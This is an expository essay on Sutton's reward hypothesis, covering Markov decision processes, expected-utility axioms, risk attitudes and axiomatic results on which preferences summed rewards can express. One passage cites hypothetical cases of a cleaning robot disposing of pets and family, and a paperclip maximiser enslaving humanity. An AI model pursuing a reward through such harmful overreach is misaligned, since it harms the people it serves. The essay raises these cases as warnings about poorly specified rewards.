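# The Reward Hypothesis and Which Preferences Expected Cumulative Reward Can Express

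## Rewards, trajectories and attitudes to risk

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, is the claim that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some such reward. Anyone who builds a system this way has to express what they want as numerical rewards, and it is an open question whether everything a person might reasonably want can be expressed like this. Attitudes to risk are the main source of doubt. A person may prefer a modest, reliable result to a gamble with a better average, and it is not obvious that maximizing the expected sum of any reward would lead an agent to choose as that person does.

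### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Andrew Barto set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent, which learns and makes decisions, interacts in discrete steps with an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. Under the Markov property, the probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto regard this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include anything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

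One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to its base to recharge. Each can is worth a reward of 1. Searching is always safe when the battery is high, but when it is low, searching may drain it completely. Someone then has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3 and starts again with a high battery.

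Suppose the robot begins with a high battery, searches, finds two cans and ends the step with a low battery. It searches again and its battery runs out. After the rescue it waits, and someone brings it one can. The rewards in this run are 2, −3 and 1, and their sum, the return, is 0. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the part that has happened so far is the history.

Often the designer scales down later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

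G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the robot's return is 2 − 2.7 + 0.81, or 0.11. If the rewards are bounded, a discount below 1 keeps the return finite even when the run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. If the task has a natural end, as a game of chess does, γ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards. In every case, the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on.

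A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. For the robot, "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. This one depends only on the current state, as policies in the textbook do, but a policy may also depend on the history, e.g. "search until three cans are in the bin, then wait". The policy and the environment's randomness together determine the probability of each trajectory. A policy's expected return is the average return over trajectories, weighted by these probabilities. The standard aim in reinforcement learning is to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

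Rewards differ in the same way. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, whereas a history-dependent reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The robot's reward is Markov, since a can is worth 1 whether it is the first or the hundredth. But an owner who needs only fifty cans has no use for a fifty-first. The robot's battery level is enough to predict the result of its next action, but a state that is sufficient for prediction can still omit something the owner cares about, in this case the number of cans already in the bin.

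### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

When an agent chooses a policy in an uncertain environment, it chooses a probability distribution over trajectories, usually called a lottery, rather than a single trajectory. A goal therefore has to rank lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a ranking of outcomes alone is not enough to do this. If someone prefers x to y and y to z, we still don't know whether they consider y better or worse than an even chance of x or z.

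In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as a judgment, so an agent with no view on how two lotteries compare violates completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, where a reasonable person might decline to rank the options.

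Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The standard defence is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C can be led to trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A, ending up with A again but less money.

Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for an improvement if its chance is small enough. Many people resist this when the bad outcome is their own death and the improvement is £10. But as Stefánsson observes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

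The fourth axiom, independence, is the one that most constrains attitudes to risk. It states that A is at least as good as B if and only if the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every probability p above 0 and below 1. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with two coins that have the same chance of heads. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and is hiding the result. If it landed tails, your choice makes no difference because you get chocolate either way, and if it landed heads, you are choosing between the apple and the banana.

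Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ is the sum of pᵢu(xᵢ) over all i.

The proof constructs the numbers by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees that the agent regards some gamble between the best and the worst as exactly as good. The outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise.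 Bangkok then has a utility of 0.75. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, and the traveller's preferences would be the same. Utility is unique only up to scale and shift, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. We can therefore compare the gap between Cardiff and Bangkok with the gap between Bangkok and Amsterdam, but it is meaningless to say that Bangkok is four times as good as Amsterdam.

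When the outcomes are trajectories, the theorem yields one number for each whole trajectory. The four axioms don't guarantee that this number is a sum of rewards received along the way. That requires a fifth axiom about how preferences behave over time.

### Risk aversion, and what it is about

A person is risk-averse in money, or in any other quantity, if they prefer its possible amounts to be less spread out around the same average. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework, such a person has a concave utility function, so each additional pound adds less utility than the one before. For example, if a person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive, an even chance of £0 or £100 has an expected utility of half of 0 plus half of 10, or 5. A certain £25 has the same utility, so they would accept any sure payment above £25 instead of the gamble, even though the gamble pays £50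 on average. If their utility function were a straight line, only the average would matter, and they would want at least £50.

Concave utility means that each further unit is worth less to someone than the last. This differs from disliking spread in outcomes for its own sake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a person might have that dislike even though each cup of coffee pleases them exactly as much as the last. Such a person may rank lotteries in ways that violate independence, in which case no utility function of any shape fits their preferences.

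Risk aversion in the ordinary sense of concave utility is therefore compatible with maximizing an expectation. Stefánsson points out that expected utility theory assumes neutrality to risk with respect to utility, but not with respect to the outcomes that have the utility. The person above turns down fair gambles for money but is indifferent between 5 units of utility for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10 units, because that is how the theorem constructs the units.

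The reward for a step can be a concave function of the money or goods that the step brings in. For example, if the designer of a program that runs a market stall sets each day's reward at the square root of the day's takings, the program will turn down a fair bet on any single day's takings. It is easy to confuse this with risk aversion about the total of the rewards. Whether an agent can have that kind of risk aversion is a separate question, which a concave reward for each step does not settle.

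Suppose the stall is open for two days and there is no discount. Under the first plan, it takes either £100 each day or nothing on either day, with equal probability. Under the second, it always takes £100 on one day and nothing on the other. With square-root rewards, a £100 day earns a reward of 10. The first plan returns 20 or 0 with equal probability, for an expected return of 10, and the second always returns 10. The program therefore ranks the plans equally, but an owner with rent due on the third day would not, because the first plan leaves either £200 or nothing and the second always leaves £100.

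*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a similar example in terms of rewards. We might prefer a policy that reliably achieves a reward of 5 to one that achieves 11 half of the time and otherwise nothing, although the second averages 5.5. In a given case, someone with this preference may well have written down the wrong rewards, and better ones would give the reliable policy the higher expected return. But this solution works only if such rewards exist and can be assigned based on the latest step alone. Other research keeps the rewards and changes what the agent maximizes. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) surveys methods that replace the expected sum with a criterion that also accounts for fluctuations around the mean.

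### An illustration: luck, then a choice

The numbers in the following game are invented for illustration. Its structure comes from an example by Bowling and colleagues, in which an agent first experiences a chance event it cannot control and then chooses between two actions.

The agent first receives either 0 or 10 points with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure 4 points and a fair coin flip that gives 0 or 10. The state at the moment of choice does not record the first result, but it is still Markov because neither the sure reward nor the odds of the coin flip depend on that result.

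Three policies are of interest: always taking the safe option, always gambling, and playing safe after a 0 but gambling after a 10.

| Policy | Total points, with probabilities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 4 (1/2), 14 (1/2) | 9 |
| Always gamble | 0 (1/4), 10 (1/2), 20 (1/4) | 10 |
| Safe after 0, gamble after 10 | 4 (1/2), 10 (1/4), 20 (1/4) | 9.5 |

Always gambling has the highest average, because the coin flip is worth 5 points on average against a sure 4, but one time in four it leaves the agent with nothing. The mixed policy averages half a point less but never ends below 4. Always playing safe has the same worst case and a lower average. Someone who owes 4 points at the end of the game, and otherwise wants as many as possible, has good reason to choose the mixed policy. But an agent can follow it only by remembering the first result, since a policy that depends only on the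 state must be the same whether the agent won or lost the first flip.

Which rankings of lotteries like these can a reward function reproduce?

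## Sutton's claim and the case for it

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he put on a web page in 2004, is that any goal can be expressed as maximizing some reward. He wrote that "goals and purposes" of every kind can be "well thought of" as maximizing the "expected value" of the "cumulative sum" of a "received scalar signal", which he calls the reward. The textbook by Sutton and Barto repeats the wording. Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, shares the credit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel, Precup and colleagues, including Littman, calls it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" and cites a 2017 lecture by Littman alongside Sutton's page.

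According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), the hypothesis began as a way to organize thinking about goals, much like the expected utility hypothesis before it. Researchers in the field now often take it for granted.

### What the wording leaves open

The "goals and purposes" could belong to the agent or to its designer. Bowling and colleagues treat these as separate cases, since a designer may care about things the agent never observes. For example, the designer of an office robot may want the office to be quiet even though the robot has no microphone.

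It is also unclear what a goal is a preference about. Bowling and colleagues take it to be about histories, meaning what happens, and the environment determines which histories are possible. Abel, Precup and colleagues take it to be about behaviour. In one version of their set-up, which Abel and Ho (2026) describe in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a goal simply divides policies into good and bad ones. Sutton counts something as a goal only if pursuing it affects the world. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that predicting the next word of a text is not a goal because the prediction does not influence what comes next.

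"Well thought of" is the vaguest part. Bowling and colleagues read it strictly, as requiring that every goal have a reward that ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. A more lenient reading might require only that the reward rank the best policy first. Sutton's own standard may differ from both. In a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarizes in *Rich Sutton*, he adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. If "well thought of" means "usefully thought of", a reward that matches a goal perfectly but is too unwieldy to write down does little to support the hypothesis, and a small mismatch between reward and goal would not refute it.

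"Expected value" means that only the average return counts, however widely the possible returns are spread. A defender can reply that the rewards may already reflect an attitude to risk. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, includes "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities" among the things a scalar reward can represent. This is correct for risk in the amount a single step brings in, as with the market stall's square-root rewards, but much less clear for risk in the total return.

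"Cumulative sum" does not specify a discount or an end point. Silver and colleagues allow a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum, or the average reward per step. Bowling and colleagues cover all of these with a discount that may vary with the kind of step, and they prefer the policy whose total is eventually higher and stays higher. Suppose one policy earns 10 at the start and then 1 per step, while another earns 2 per step, with no discount. Both totals grow forever, so the infinite sums can't rank the policies. But the totals are equal after ten steps and the second is higher from then on, so the second policy is better. If two policies kept overtaking each other forever, this definition would not rank them.

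A "scalar" is a single number, so the signal cannot give separate values for cleanliness and speed. "Received" suggests that the number comes from outside, and in Silver and colleagues' account the environment emits it at every step. Bowling and colleagues also allow the agent to compute the reward from its own observations. The words "scalar" and "received" leave open how far the signal may depend on the past. A history-dependent reward can express more goals than a Markov reward, but computing it may require remembering everything that has happened.

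### The case for a single number

Anyone who wants several things has to decide how much of one to give up for another, and a scalar reward forces them to make these trade-offs. A kitchen robot with ten minutes left can wash glasses or mop the floor. If each clean glass earns a reward of 1 and a clean floor earns 5, the robot can settle every choice of this kind, and an owner who dislikes the result knows which numbers to change.

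Silver and colleagues use the board game Go as an illustration. Researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately, with a different objective for each, and had great difficulty combining them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero instead received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned to balance attack against defence and influence against territory, because each mattered only through its effect on the result. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was very impressed that AlphaZero would give up pieces for a better position and wait patiently for the benefit. But the rules of Go determine the winner, whereas the kitchen robot's owner has to invent the exchange rate between glasses and floors. An owner who cannot say how many clean floors would make up for a broken heirloom will not know which number to write, even though the reward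 requires one.

Reward can also express very different goals. When Patel asked what a general agent's reward function would be, Sutton replied that it was arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it might have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain. He would add a component for coming to understand the agent's environment. Silver and colleagues point out that people can also supply the reward, by clicking a thumbs-up button or filling in a questionnaire. This allows for goals that people can't define in advance but recognize when they see them.

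The practical argument is that rewards make learning possible. Suppose a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with no discount. Its expected return from any position is its probability of winning from there. The program estimates this probability at 0.5, captures a bishop, and now estimates 0.6. It has not received any reward yet, but the rise suggests that the capture was a good move, so the program becomes more likely to make such moves and raises its estimate for the earlier position. This is temporal-difference learning, one of the methods Sutton is known for. He told Patel that a person who spends ten years building a company learns in the same way, because each sign of progress raises the expectation of success and so rewards the steps that led to it.

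Because the objective is an expected sum, the average return from a position equals the average next reward plus the average return after it. The program can therefore store one number for each position and ignore how it got there. A criterion that depends on the spread of the total generally cannot be split this way. Abel and Ho note that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by solving the shorter problems that remain after each step, and so fit many existing algorithms for planning and learning. This is a strong reason to use summed rewards wherever they fit, but it is not evidence that they fit every goal.

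Silver and colleagues also argue that no alternative to reward is as general. An agent that only learns to predict its observations has no basis for choosing an action. An agent that imitates people has one, but may be limited to what people already do. An agent that minimizes surprise cannot be given whatever goal its designer chooses. These are good arguments against doing without reward, but they do not apply to proposals that add to it, such as using several rewards at once or a criterion that accounts for risk. Silver and colleagues regard those proposals as solutions to special cases, and say that a solution to the general problem will also cover the special cases.

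Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse this argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that a single reward is a list of rewards with one item, so the scalar case is the special one. They add that maximizing an expected sum is likewise a special case of accounting for risk. They are right about which problem is more general, because an agent that can take the spread of outcomes into account can also ignore it and maximize the expected sum, but the reverse isn't true.

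Sutton still treats reward as central. He and David Silver expect an "era of experience", in which AI systems learn mainly from what happens when they act. In the Patel interview he described life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence as changing the actions to increase the rewards. In his view, reward also determines which actions are right, because "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". This works from the agent's point of view, but a designer can hardly accept it as a definition, since they may have chosen the wrong reward.

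Sutton is aware that the hypothesis can sound reductive, even demeaning. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he told the psychologist Stephen Hanson, "Maybe we are just reward maximisers", and compared the idea to the fact that people are made of atoms, which few now find upsetting. In 2023 he discussed the hypothesis at a conference in Toronto with Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports that both considered it fundamental to explaining moral thinking. For example, people may pick up their litter partly because others approve. Sutton and Haas disagreed about how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

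Taha's account includes an athlete who trains through pain to achieve something later. The reward here is the achievement, so a reward need not be a pleasant sensation. But if we define the reward as whatever the athlete turns out to pursue, nothing an athlete does could count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is easier to test as a claim about preferences, because we can work out which preferences a sum of numbers can represent.

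### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose a separate hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble might lead a capable agent to study the tides, invent tools and found a pebble-collecting company. In a footnote, Silver et al. warn against confusing their hypothesis with the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals that rewards can represent rather than the abilities an agent develops in pursuing one of them.

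Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Pebble-collecting might produce great intelligence even if some human goals had no matching reward, and maximizing reward might seldom produce much intelligence even if every goal had a matching reward. The title is also easy to misread. Sutton explained to Hanson that reward is enough to specify the problem, but an agent still needs a model of the world to solve it. McGill University course slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better slogan, which would leave open whether all goals are rewards.

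Vamplew and colleagues accept that intelligence may involve maximizing something, but deny that a single number is enough. One of their arguments is that maximizing a weighted sum of objectives can never lead to certain compromises. Suppose a robot has three policies. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. An owner who wants some of each prefers the third. If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights ranks the third policy highest.

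This rules out weighted sums, but not all scalar rewards. A single reward at the end of the run, equal to the lower of the two totals, gives the compromise 4 and the other policies 0. However, assigning this reward requires keeping track of both totals.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic goals, which give one objective absolute priority. If safety comes first, no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety, and speed matters only between equally safe options. In general, no single number can represent such a goal. With finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety reproduces the ranking, because there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between policies. But a weight that is large enough in one environment may be too small in another.

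The biological evidence is less convincing. Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have many drives whose relative importance changes, since food matters more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats the objection, using appetite and the desire for sleep as the example. But Silver and colleagues count the agent's body as part of the environment, so the state can include hunger, and the reward for eating can depend on it. Vamplew and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with one overall reward might develop several internal ones, as evolution has produced animals with many drives. They consider it more practical to build in several rewards from the start, partly because the agent can then adapt quickly when its goals change. This could be good advice for designing agents even if the reward hypothesis were true.

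In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) discusses Silver and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness. Such a robot might end the mess by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person has to impose constraints beforehand, because the robot can't reasonably be left to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Vamplew and colleagues have a similar worry about the pebble collector, which reminds them of the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. But a robot that could do these things would be highly capable, as the 2021 hypothesis predicts. The examples are better understood as warnings about simple rewards. If the reward hypothesis is true, some reward expresses the goal of cleaning without hurting anyone, but we would still have to find it.

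Glukhov's other examples are the typical innovator, who can expect to gain little or nothing because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and the typical criminal, who would do better in legal work. These examples are evidence against the claim that people maximize wealth, but a defender could say that the innovator's reward includes a sense of calling. Glukhov anticipates this reply and objects that if reward includes so much, we can no longer identify what people are maximizing or how they would know. This is a reasonable objection to reward as an explanation of human behaviour, but it has less force for artificial agents, because their designers choose the reward.

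### A reward for following a given policy

In one sense the reward hypothesis is easy to prove. For any policy that prescribes a single action in each state, a designer can give the agent +1 whenever it takes that action and −1 whenever it takes another. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always complies has a return of 10, and a single departure at step k lowers the return by 2 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. Following the policy is therefore optimal, and the reward is Markov because it depends only on the current state and action. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a reward chosen for the purpose can in principle induce any behaviour, but they intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger.

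The drawback is that the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state. Designers usually give an agent a goal so that it will work this out itself. Bowling and colleagues cite the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". They object that if the goal is just a policy, the agent has hardly anything to compute beyond carrying it out.

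This reward also fails to rank the other policies sensibly. Suppose the can-collecting robot is supposed to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. If it once waits for a can on a low battery, it loses 2, scaled down by the discount. If it searches instead and its battery runs flat, it loses the same amount, although someone has to rescue it. A harmless wait at step 2 even loses the robot more (1.8) than a flat battery at step 10 (less than 0.8). The reward penalizes departures from the policy regardless of their consequences, so an agent that cannot follow the policy perfectly gets no guidance about which mistakes to avoid.

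The same problem arises when circumstances change. Abel and Ho explain that psychologists distinguish goals from habits by, for example, moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, that shows it was seeking the water. If it keeps going there, it was acting out of habit, but it would still receive a reward for following a fixed policy.

The method has limits even when the goal is only to pick out one best policy. If the desired policy is to toss a coin between two actions, a reward that makes both worth taking lets the agent earn just as much by always choosing the same one. The policy must also depend only on the current state. A Markov reward therefore cannot pick out the mixed policy in the game with the two coin flips, because that policy depends on the result of the first flip.

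## The conditions under which a preference can be written as a reward

In three papers published between 2019 and 2023, researchers asked which preferences the reward hypothesis is true for, rather than whether it is true. Their answers are sets of axioms, and in the two later papers a preference has a matching reward if and only if it satisfies the axioms. Bowling and colleagues, in the last of the three, write that their account specifies the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than affirming or refuting it.

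If the reward may depend on the history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough for a preference to be written as a reward. They provide a utility for every history, and the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility. For the owner who needs only fifty soda cans, utility rises by 1 with each can up to the fiftieth and then stays level, so the reward is 1 for each of the first fifty cans and 0 for every later one. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, so their expected sum ranks all lotteries as the owner does.

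In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) state this result for runs of a fixed length. They were interested in systems that learn from people's comparisons, such as language models, because researchers usually assume that those comparisons reflect some reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward may require more memory than an agent has. Markov rewards avoid this problem but can express only some preferences.

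### A discount that varies

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, began with the discount. Researchers usually fix one discount factor for every step, and Pitis gives an example of preferences that no such factor fits. An agent walks forever along the side of a cliff, which has a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Someone assigns these utilities:

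| Starting path | What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Stays forever | 100 |
| Middle | Stays forever | 0 |
| High | Stays forever | 50 |
| Middle | Jumps to the low path at once | 80 |
| High | Jumps to the middle, then to the low path | 70 |
| Middle | Stays one step, then jumps down | 70 |
| High | Stays one step, then jumps down twice | 60 |

These numbers look rational, but no reward that depends only on the current path and the action can reproduce them with a constant discount γ. Under those assumptions, an agent that stays on the middle path for one step receives the reward for that step plus γ times 80. The total must be 70, so the reward for staying in the middle is 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for staying on the high path is 60 − 70γ, which is lower by 10 − 10γ. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by 1 − γ, so staying in the middle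 forever must be worth 10 more than staying high forever, whatever γ is. The person who set the utilities wanted it to be worth 50 less.

The preferences do fit if the discount can vary. In one solution from Pitis, staying high earns 25 and multiplies the value of the future by 0.5, while staying in the middle earns 0 and multiplies it by 0.875. Staying high forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying high for one step before descending is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required.

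Pitis derives this kind of discount from seven axioms. Four are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to pairs of a starting state and a policy. Pitis ranks these pairs rather than trajectories alone because it is unclear whether to judge a trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. For example, an agent might take a dangerous route and get through by luck. The ranking of the pairs must not depend on the time or the history. A designer can meet this requirement by adding to the state any history that affects the preference.

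The other three axioms concern policies. Two policies that produce exactly the same behaviour from the starting state must be equally good, even if they differ in situations that never arise. As n grows, following a policy for n steps and then switching to another must become as good as never switching. The third and most important axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that the policies available after an action be ranked the same way just before the action as just after it. For example, if someone about to board a train would rather visit the museum than the park when they arrive, they must still prefer the museum after boarding.

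The formula for the discount follows because utility is unique up to scale and shift. One utility function ranks the plans before the action and another ranks them after it. If the rankings agree, the two functions can differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The shift is the reward for the action and the scale is the discount. For an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows policy Π,

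U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the possible next states.

The scale Γ has to be positive, but it can exceed 1 at some steps. Suppose that trying to stay on the high path gives a reward of 25 and multiplies the utility of what follows by 1.2, but half the time the agent trips and slides down to the middle. If the agent keeps trying to stay high until it trips, then jumps to the low path, its utility is U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80), which gives U = 182.5. A run in which it never tripped would have infinite value, but the probability of such a run is zero.

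Meyer and Epstein had earlier derived the same formula with a multiplier of at most 1. They assumed that every sequence of steps has a bounded utility, and repeating a step with a multiplier above 1 often enough would push the utility past any bound. Pitis replies that an agent doesn't need preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White makes the same pawn move over and over.

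A constant discount can still express the best policy, even where it cannot express the whole ranking. Let U* be the utility of acting optimally. For any γ below 1, Pitis sets the reward to

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

which is the utility of taking the action and then acting optimally, minus the discounted utility of acting optimally from the next state. The original best policy then has the highest expected return, and its return equals its utility. On the cliff with γ = 0.9, the rewards are 10 for walking on the low path, −10 for jumping to it, −2 for jumping from the high path to the middle, −2 for staying in the middle and −3 for staying high. An agent that maximizes its return jumps down as soon as it can, which is what the designer wants.

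These rewards can mislead an agent that fails to find the best policy. Suppose an agent on the high path will either stay there forever or jump to the middle and stay there forever. Staying has a return of −30 and jumping has a return of −20, so jumping is better under these rewards. But in the solution with a varying discount, staying has a utility of 50 and jumping has a utility of −2. Pitis regards such reversals as potentially serious because every agent may fall short of the best policy in a complicated world.

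### Memorylessness, additivity and path-obliviousness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached the same formula with a shorter derivation. They rank lotteries over finite trajectories and need to add only one axiom, memorylessness, to the usual four. Under this axiom, if L and M are lotteries that start where a trajectory τ ends, then τ followed by L is at least as good as τ followed by M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

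Suppose a walker can reach a village through the woods or along the road, and can then eat at a café or a pub. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone allow the walker to prefer the café after the woods but the pub after the road. Memorylessness rules this out, so the walker can choose where to eat without remembering how they got to the village.

By the same argument about scale and shift, the utility of a step t followed by a trajectory τ is

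u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

where the dot means "followed by", r(t) is a reward, m(t) is a positive multiplier and the empty trajectory has a utility of 0. Two numbers for each step now replace one number for each whole trajectory. If the environment is Markov and every policy has a well-defined value, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

The multiplier can express preferences that a plain sum cannot. Suppose the café has a reward of 4 and the pub 3. The walk through the woods has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5. The road has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 2, perhaps because it is so tiring that any meal matters more afterwards. The woods and the café total 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, while the road and the pub total 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The walker therefore prefers the road and the pub, even though each is the worse option on its own.

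Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate memorylessness by analogy with the Markov property. They find it reasonable to assume that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it also contains everything relevant to comparing futures. But a state can be enough to predict the future without being enough to compare futures, as the example of the owner who needs only fifty cans shows. They recognize that some goals are not memoryless, and suggest adding more of the past to the state for those goals.

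Additivity is a stronger axiom than memorylessness, and it removes the multiplier. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the walker goes out or stays at home with a cake, and the walker is indifferent between two offers. The first is the café if they go out and a small cake if they stay in. The second is the pub if they go out and a large cake if they stay in. The café is then better than the pub by as much as the large cake is better than the small one. Additivity requires this difference to be the same whether the walker goes through the woods or along the road, whereas memorylessness requires only that the café be better in both cases. With the numbers above, the café beats the pub by 0.5 after the woods and by 2 after the road, so the walker's preferences are memoryless but not additive.

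In symbols, let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end where L and M begin, let N and K be any lotteries, and write ≿ for "is at least as good as". Additivity requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁.

To see why the multiplier must be 1, start with an even chance of τ or the empty trajectory ε. This is the same lottery as an even chance of ε or τ. Additivity allows us to put a step t before the first item on each side:

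½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ

where ~ means that the person is indifferent. In terms of utility, r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1 as long as u(τ) is not 0. The utility of a trajectory is then the plain sum of its rewards. The woods and the café are now worth 6, and the road and the pub are worth 4.

This sum has no discount, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the environment can have the same effect as one. If each step ends the run with probability 1 − γ, the agent reaches a reward k steps away with probability γᵏ, so the reward contributes γᵏ times its size to the average.

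They also admit that additivity is difficult to interpret, and suggest a test. If some parts of a trajectory are fixed, a person with additive preferences can choose each of the remaining parts separately and ignore the fixed ones. This test can rule out additive preferences but can't confirm them, because a person who passes may still violate the axiom in other ways.

Path-obliviousness is stronger still. It requires that only the first and last states matter, so a trajectory's utility is a difference in potential, φ(end) − φ(start). If φ is 0 at home, 3 in the village and 10 on the summit, every route from home to the summit is worth 10, going from the village to the summit is worth 7, and a round trip is worth 0. The walker can no longer prefer the woods to the road. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples of such goals. Gymnastics and diving differ because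 how the athlete performs matters.

### Goals over histories and endless tasks

Bowling and colleagues also define preferences over lotteries, but they don't assume that the agent observes a Markov state. Their agent receives observations and takes actions, and the environment's response may depend on everything that has happened. A goal is a ranking of lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. The ranking isn't tied to a particular environment, so a cleaning robot can have the same goal in a familiar kitchen and in one it has never seen.

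For endless runs, "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" applies the same rule to lotteries as to totals, that one must eventually become better and stay better. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onwards, its lottery over the first n steps is always at least as good as the other's.

This rule ranks policies by their average reward per step when the averages differ, and it can break ties when they are equal. For example, suppose two policies both earn 1 per step, but one also collects a bonus of 5 at the start. Their long-run averages are equal, but the rule prefers the policy with the bonus because its total is always 5 higher.

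Abel and Ho call this rule, which Abel helped propose, a natural way to compare policies but "just one choice". Pitis instead requires the utility of a policy's first n steps to converge as n grows, and an undiscounted total may never converge. Someone who judges infinite runs by another rule could accept all the axioms and still reject the conclusion about policies.

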